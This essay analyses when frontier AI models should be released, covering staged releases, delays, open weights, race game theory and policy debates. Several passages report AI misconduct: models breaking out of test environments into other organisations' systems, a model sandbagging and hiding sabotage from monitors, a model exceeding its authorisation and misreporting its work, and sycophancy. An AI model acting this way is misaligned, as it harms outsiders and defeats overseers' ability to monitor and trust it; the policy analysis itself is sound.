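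Anthropic was able to release the model sooner partly because it made the filters too broad. The filters sent less than 5% of sessions to the weaker Opus 4.8, but those included most questions about biology and chemistry. The company said it preferred to release the model soon and narrow the filters later. This is often better than holding back the whole model, because most users lose nothing. But much of the burden fell on biologists. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model's suspension in June, some users complained that it blocked even basic questions in their field.

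The government also ended that suspension in stages. It let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models. Defenders therefore regained the more dangerous version first, which makes sense if officials trusted those users more than the filters.

From a limited release, developers learn only how a model behaves with the people included. If fifty organisations use it to look for software flaws, developers can learn a great deal about its hacking skills but almost nothing about how it treats a lonely teenager. A staged release meant to find ethical faults would need a small, varied group of ordinary users who had agreed to take part, and researchers who talked to them as well as tracking their usage.

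### OpenAI's delay of Astra

OpenAI combined a delay with a staged release for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached the critical level, but that its safeguards were now strong enough for release.

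GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got it first, and the company promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days are useful for catching crashes and obvious mistakes, but don't give partners time to repair much software. The restriction on Astra's most advanced hacking abilities mattered more. Only a small group of testers could use them at first, and OpenAI planned to widen access as it gained confidence.

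The delay was a sacrifice for a company with a product ready to sell, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen its monitoring and train the model to refuse more attacks. In 56% of attempts at one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. But UK AISI's less favourable results came out only after the launch, and customers would have been better informed if OpenAI had waited for those results.

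Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI had also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking skills before release. It is unclear how much of the delay outside evaluators had for testing. SecureBio, which tested for biological risks, got only four working days. A delay used for a company's own work may make a model safer, but it does little to help the public verify the result.

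OpenAI released Astra with at least one serious problem unsolved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that staff found the model harder to monitor than its predecessor. When they told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes hide sabotage. Waiting another month would probably not have solved this, because nobody yet knows how, so q in the waiting model would be close to zero. That left OpenAI to decide, alone, whether to release the model with a known weakness or hold it back indefinitely.

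### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights lets the public check it most fully. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat the developer's tests, fine-tune the model to look for hidden abilities and examine its internal activity. The developer can't quietly replace the model, and nobody has to sign a confidentiality agreement. Users also keep their access if the company or a government changes its mind, as happened with Fable 5. Hugging Face's defenders benefited from an open model when the closed ones refused to help them.

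But a developer can't take back weights it has published. If OpenAI had published the weights of its flattering GPT-4o, it could have released a better version, but people could have kept using the old one. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute made this point soon after OpenAI rolled the model back. This might not matter much for flattery, since most people would switch. But if a model can design a dangerous virus, the few people who refuse to switch would be the ones to worry about, and they could also remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

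The public therefore gets its best chance to find a dangerous ability just when no one can contain it any longer. If there is any real chance of catastrophic misuse, developers of open models should wait longer than developers of closed ones, because they can't withdraw the model after release and H includes all the harm that withdrawing it could have prevented.

Developers who plan to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through their own servers. Users would find many of the common faults while the developer could still fix them, and evaluators with white-box access could look for rarer ones. Developers could also follow OpenAI, which had outsiders review its worst-case experiments with gpt-oss before it published the weights. For a small model with no dangerous abilities, a long wait would mostly deprive researchers of something useful.

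### Harm before any release

A model can be dangerous during testing, but all these options are based on the assumption that it becomes dangerous when customers get it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not learn that its models had hacked Hugging Face until a week afterwards.

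A rule about releases could not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have stopped the break-in. If so, the models were in this respect more dangerous in OpenAI's tests than they would have been when used by customers.

More testing can therefore add to the risk. If R is the expected harm from each week of testing, waiting is worthwhile only if:

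p × q × H > (B + R) × T

For example, a 0.1% weekly chance of an incident that did $5 billion of damage would add $5 million to the expected cost of each week. That is only a sixth of the $30 million in the earlier example, but poor containment or a more capable model could make it much larger. The damage would also fall on outsiders who had no say in the test.

Developers can lower R without shortening the tests. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to isolate its systems better and expand its monitoring. An outside evaluator could check such protections before a developer runs dangerous tests. This would not delay the release if the evaluator started while the model was still in training.

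## How competition affects the decision to release

A developer that waits for a longer test may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even when the longer test would be good for society. Fear of that loss can lead every company to release early, even if they would all prefer to wait.

### A game between two companies

Suppose companies A and B each have a new model ready and must choose between releasing it now and waiting for an independent check. The numbers measure how well each company does, with A's result first.

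| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true of B. So both release and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

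A fine for releasing without the check can change the outcome. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. Releasing early gains a company 1 whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty above 1 makes waiting the better choice. With an expected penalty of 1.5, for example, a company that releases alone gets 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by waiting, and one that releases alongside its rival gets 0.5 instead of 1.

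If the regulator catches only half of the violations, the fine must be more than 2 points. Detection should be easy if the law requires an evaluator to publish its finding before the launch, because nobody can hide a public launch. It would be much harder if a company could simply say that a private check had taken place. If one point in the game is worth $100 million, even a company that is certain to be caught will release early unless the fine exceeds $100 million, which is a hundred times the maximum fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act.

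Companies release models repeatedly, which gives them another reason to wait. Suppose two companies both wait until one releases early, after which both always release early. The company that releases early first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Waiting is worthwhile if the company values each round at least half as much as the one before. This arrangement works only if each company can tell whether the other waited, which it would learn from an evaluator's published finding.

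### A third company outside the rule

Suppose the fine doesn't apply to a third company, C, perhaps because it is based abroad. C releases immediately. If its model is as good as the others, A and B each get 1 for waiting, instead of the 3 they would have got without C. They still obey the rule, because releasing would get them 2 minus a fine of more than 1. But the public now has an unchecked model, and A and B have a strong reason to lobby against the rule.

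If C's model is a year behind, few customers will switch to it, so the rule will do little harm to A and B. Lawmakers can also apply the rule to every model sold in their market, wherever the developer is based, as the EU does with its AI Act. That doesn't work well for models with public weights, which people can download from anywhere.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants regulation to cover all American frontier developers, including those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that expensive rules would protect established companies from new ones. This is a reasonable worry, but exempting every small company would put some of them in C's position. It would be better to exempt models well behind the frontier and let a pooled fund pay for evaluating start-ups' models that are near it.

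### A model of a race

The companies in the game can only wait or release. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let them choose how careful to be. Their model has n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, and makes these assumptions:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
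- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams.

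Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The answer depends on what the teams know about one another. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
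| Only their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In the first column, two teams that know nothing each expect to win half the time. If one of them reduces its safety slightly, by ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2, but its chance of causing a disaster also rises by about ε/2. It gains nothing, so both teams take every precaution.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. With a capability of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.25. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. The leader cuts its precautions until the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own further, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1, a leader ahead by only 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster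 is 80%. At the same enmity, a leader ahead by 1 or more takes every precaution.

When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, teams can be safer if they know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. For two teams with enmity (e) and the relative importance of skill (μ) both at 0.5, the risk is 67% when they know everyone's capability and 78% when each knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 50%, when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own.

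The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model describes a single race in which the winner takes everything. Today's developers sell competing AI systems at the same time and replace them every few months, so a company that comes second can soon try again. The finding about close races probably applies more widely, since a company with a comfortable lead can be more careful without falling behind.

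### Capability scores and safety findings

This result concerns only information about capabilities, so it isn't an argument against publishing safety test results. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival's unreleased model is slightly ahead, but less reason if it learns that the rival is really waiting for a safety check. Publishing capability scores and verifying safety may therefore have opposite effects. Armstrong and colleagues don't include verified safety in their model, but they warn that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements between teams harder to reach.

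Information about a model's safety is hard to separate from information useful to rivals, because a test for dangerous capabilities provides both. SecureBio's finding of no distinct step change in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities helped the public judge the risk, but it also showed OpenAI's rivals that they hadn't fallen further behind in biology. Rivals can test a model themselves once it is on sale, so keeping its capabilities secret matters mainly before launch. An evaluator could therefore announce before launch whether a model had met agreed safety conditions, and publish the scores on launch day.

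METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is a harder case, because it could encourage other companies to speed up. But rivals could probably have guessed much of this from Anthropic's releases, so secrecy would mainly have kept it from the public.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let itself adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, to make sure it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This makes some sense because withholding a dangerous ability protects few people if anyone can get it elsewhere. But if every careful company adopted the same clause, one careless company could lead all of them to lower their safeguards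 to just above its own. OpenAI would also have to judge a rival's safeguards from the outside, so an independent evaluator's findings would make a mistake less likely.

In February 2026, Anthropic scaled back a pledge to pause training its most powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. According to Mint, the company reasoned that a unilateral pause could backfire because rivals without comparable safeguards would keep releasing models, which might leave the world less safe. This could be true if the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals and would lose its influence over them. However, any company can believe this about itself. The argument is also much stronger against stopping indefinitely than against waiting a few weeks for an outside test.

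OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if others are. "There should be no qualifier on that," he told a conference in September, according to Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein*. OpenAI's own 2025 clause is a limited qualifier of this kind.

Anthropic has since slowed down without waiting for anyone else. On 30 November it announced it would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The delay may slow Anthropic less than it seems to, because the company's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project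 that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 to power ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, but cancelled the launch after the model failed safety tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for how it told users about its work. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose to work on making its next models safer.

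In the two-company game, OpenAI would have released the model, but its real incentives were probably different. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, so cancelling its successor only denied them an improvement. A model that misreports its own work is also a poor product, and programmers who relied on it would soon have noticed. One of OpenAI's agents had already got into Australia's Medicare portal in June, and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Another incident could have been very expensive for the company.

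OpenAI's cancellation is good evidence that a leading developer can put safety ahead of a launch date. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do the same over faults that wouldn't bother customers, such as a model helping a stranger make a weapon. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision before OpenAI confirmed it, so companies may have shelved other models without outsiders knowing.

### Amodei's proposal and Huang's reply

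Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly. One reason is that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI, so its capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control it. He also fears that more capable agents could repeat the Hugging Face break-in. He thinks a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months, using a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

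Amodei proposes first embedding evaluators at every frontier company, then setting common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for staff. He admits the strategy involves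 a tension, because a company has more influence when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic is currently ahead, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. A slowdown that affected every company equally could preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the rules, but Amodei could still be right about the danger.

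Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slower pace, though they disagreed on some details. Amodei wants waivers from antitrust law, which may prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down together. But The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Altman as saying that companies needn't wait for an exemption or new laws to start. Altman is right about outside testing, since a company can give evaluators more time without an agreement with its rivals.

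Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, replied on 15 September at a conference where Amodei had spoken earlier the same day. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said, according to Stanciuc's *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (2026). Huang sees safety as an engineering problem and thinks each company should test its own product, pause if development feels out of control, and release only what it is confident about. He told CBS News that the United States should go as fast as it can "irrespective of anybody else", but that Nvidia would never ship an unsafe product, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

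Huang in effect argues that the market already imposes the penalty needed in the two-company game. If a company expects to lose more than 1 in future sales by releasing an unsafe model, it will wait without any law. This can work when customers notice the fault and suffer from it themselves, as they might have with GPT-6.1 Astra. It works badly when the victims are bystanders, who have no business to take elsewhere. A company can also be confident and wrong, as OpenAI was when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Huang also has an interest in speed, since AI developers buy Nvidia's chips.

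Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also trusts the market. Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’* reports his prediction that any company that neglects alignment will fall behind. If he is right that customers will buy AI models they trust, companies should welcome independent findings, because customers can't judge a model's alignment from advertising.

Amodei and Huang agree that a company should hold back a model it believes is unsafe, but they disagree about whether anyone else should be able to force it to. Amodei's second essay calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and for a legal power to block releases. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Anthropic and Nvidia signed the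 White House accord two weeks after the conference, but it has no penalties, so it does little to change the incentives in the game.

### The argument from competition with China

President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that the United States can't risk losing its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). China's developers are company C in the two-company game. If American companies wait and Chinese ones don't, the most capable models may eventually come from a rival country where American rules don't apply.

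The strength of this argument depends on the size of the lead. Amodei said in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, or more than a few months apart from one another. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot have narrowed the gap, often at a fraction of the cost. Others think the lead is safer. The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind to threaten Western dominance, and thezvi thinks America's advantage is larger in pushing the frontier forward. These are judgements rather than measurements, and they may differ partly because catching up with a leader is easier than overtaking it.

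By Amodei's figures, a four-week wait would use up 8% to 15% of the lead. If companies kept developing their next model during the check, they would lose that time only once, because every release would come four weeks later than it otherwise would have. If they stopped all development during each check, the delays would add up. A company that now takes 75 days to produce a new model would take 103, and a rival that started six months behind and worked at the old pace would catch up in less than two years. A rule about release should therefore let companies continue other work, unless that work is itself dangerous.

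A later release could also slow China down a little. American officials and developers accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the replies of a better one. Those companies can't distill a model they can't yet use. American agencies, though, can often use a model before its public release, so a delay needn't deprive them of it.

Amodei wants to slow AI development while keeping democracies' lead "as large as possible", so he would have the United States stop selling advanced chips to China, act against smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. Lifland thinks even this would buy far too little time, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have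 American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Such a deal looks difficult. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two governments have agreed to a smaller step, setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Checks before release would be easier to agree on than a long slowdown, since China already makes companies pass tests before they offer chatbots to the public.

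### What a few weeks would cost

AEF-1 suggests 20 business days, or four weeks, for an independent evaluation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. At this pace, a leading model is its developer's newest for only two or three months. A four-week wait would take up 37% of the time between OpenAI's two launches, a substantial disadvantage for the company if its competitors don't wait too.

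The actual delay would usually be shorter because evaluators already do some testing before a launch. To reach 20 days, SecureBio would have needed one more week with GPT-6.2 Astra and about three more weeks with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have avoided some or all of that delay by giving SecureBio access earlier.

Recent experience suggests that leading companies can survive interruptions of this length. The American government's order kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June, yet in September Karpf, one of Anthropic's critics, still described the company as winning. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, cancelled its successor and still had a new flagship on sale in November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week training delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin the company.

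Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and that a race began anyway. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected it was still the right decision, but that it wasn't clear-cut. Anthropic was then a start-up of about 50 people in a market that hardly existed. A company that already has millions of users risks far less by postponing an update.

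A waiting period that applies to every company doesn't change the order in which they launch. Suppose one company finishes a model on 1 March and its rival finishes a similar one on 20 March. If both wait four weeks, the first company still launches 19 days ahead. If only the first company waits, it launches on 29 March, nine days after its rival. A common rule would remove much of the commercial cost of waiting, except when a company's competitors aren't covered by the rule.

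A company can also keep using a model internally while customers wait for it. The company then loses less by waiting, but the model can help build its successor before outsiders have finished checking it. Amodei's second essay proposes a separate waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has begun by trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day period by about two weeks.
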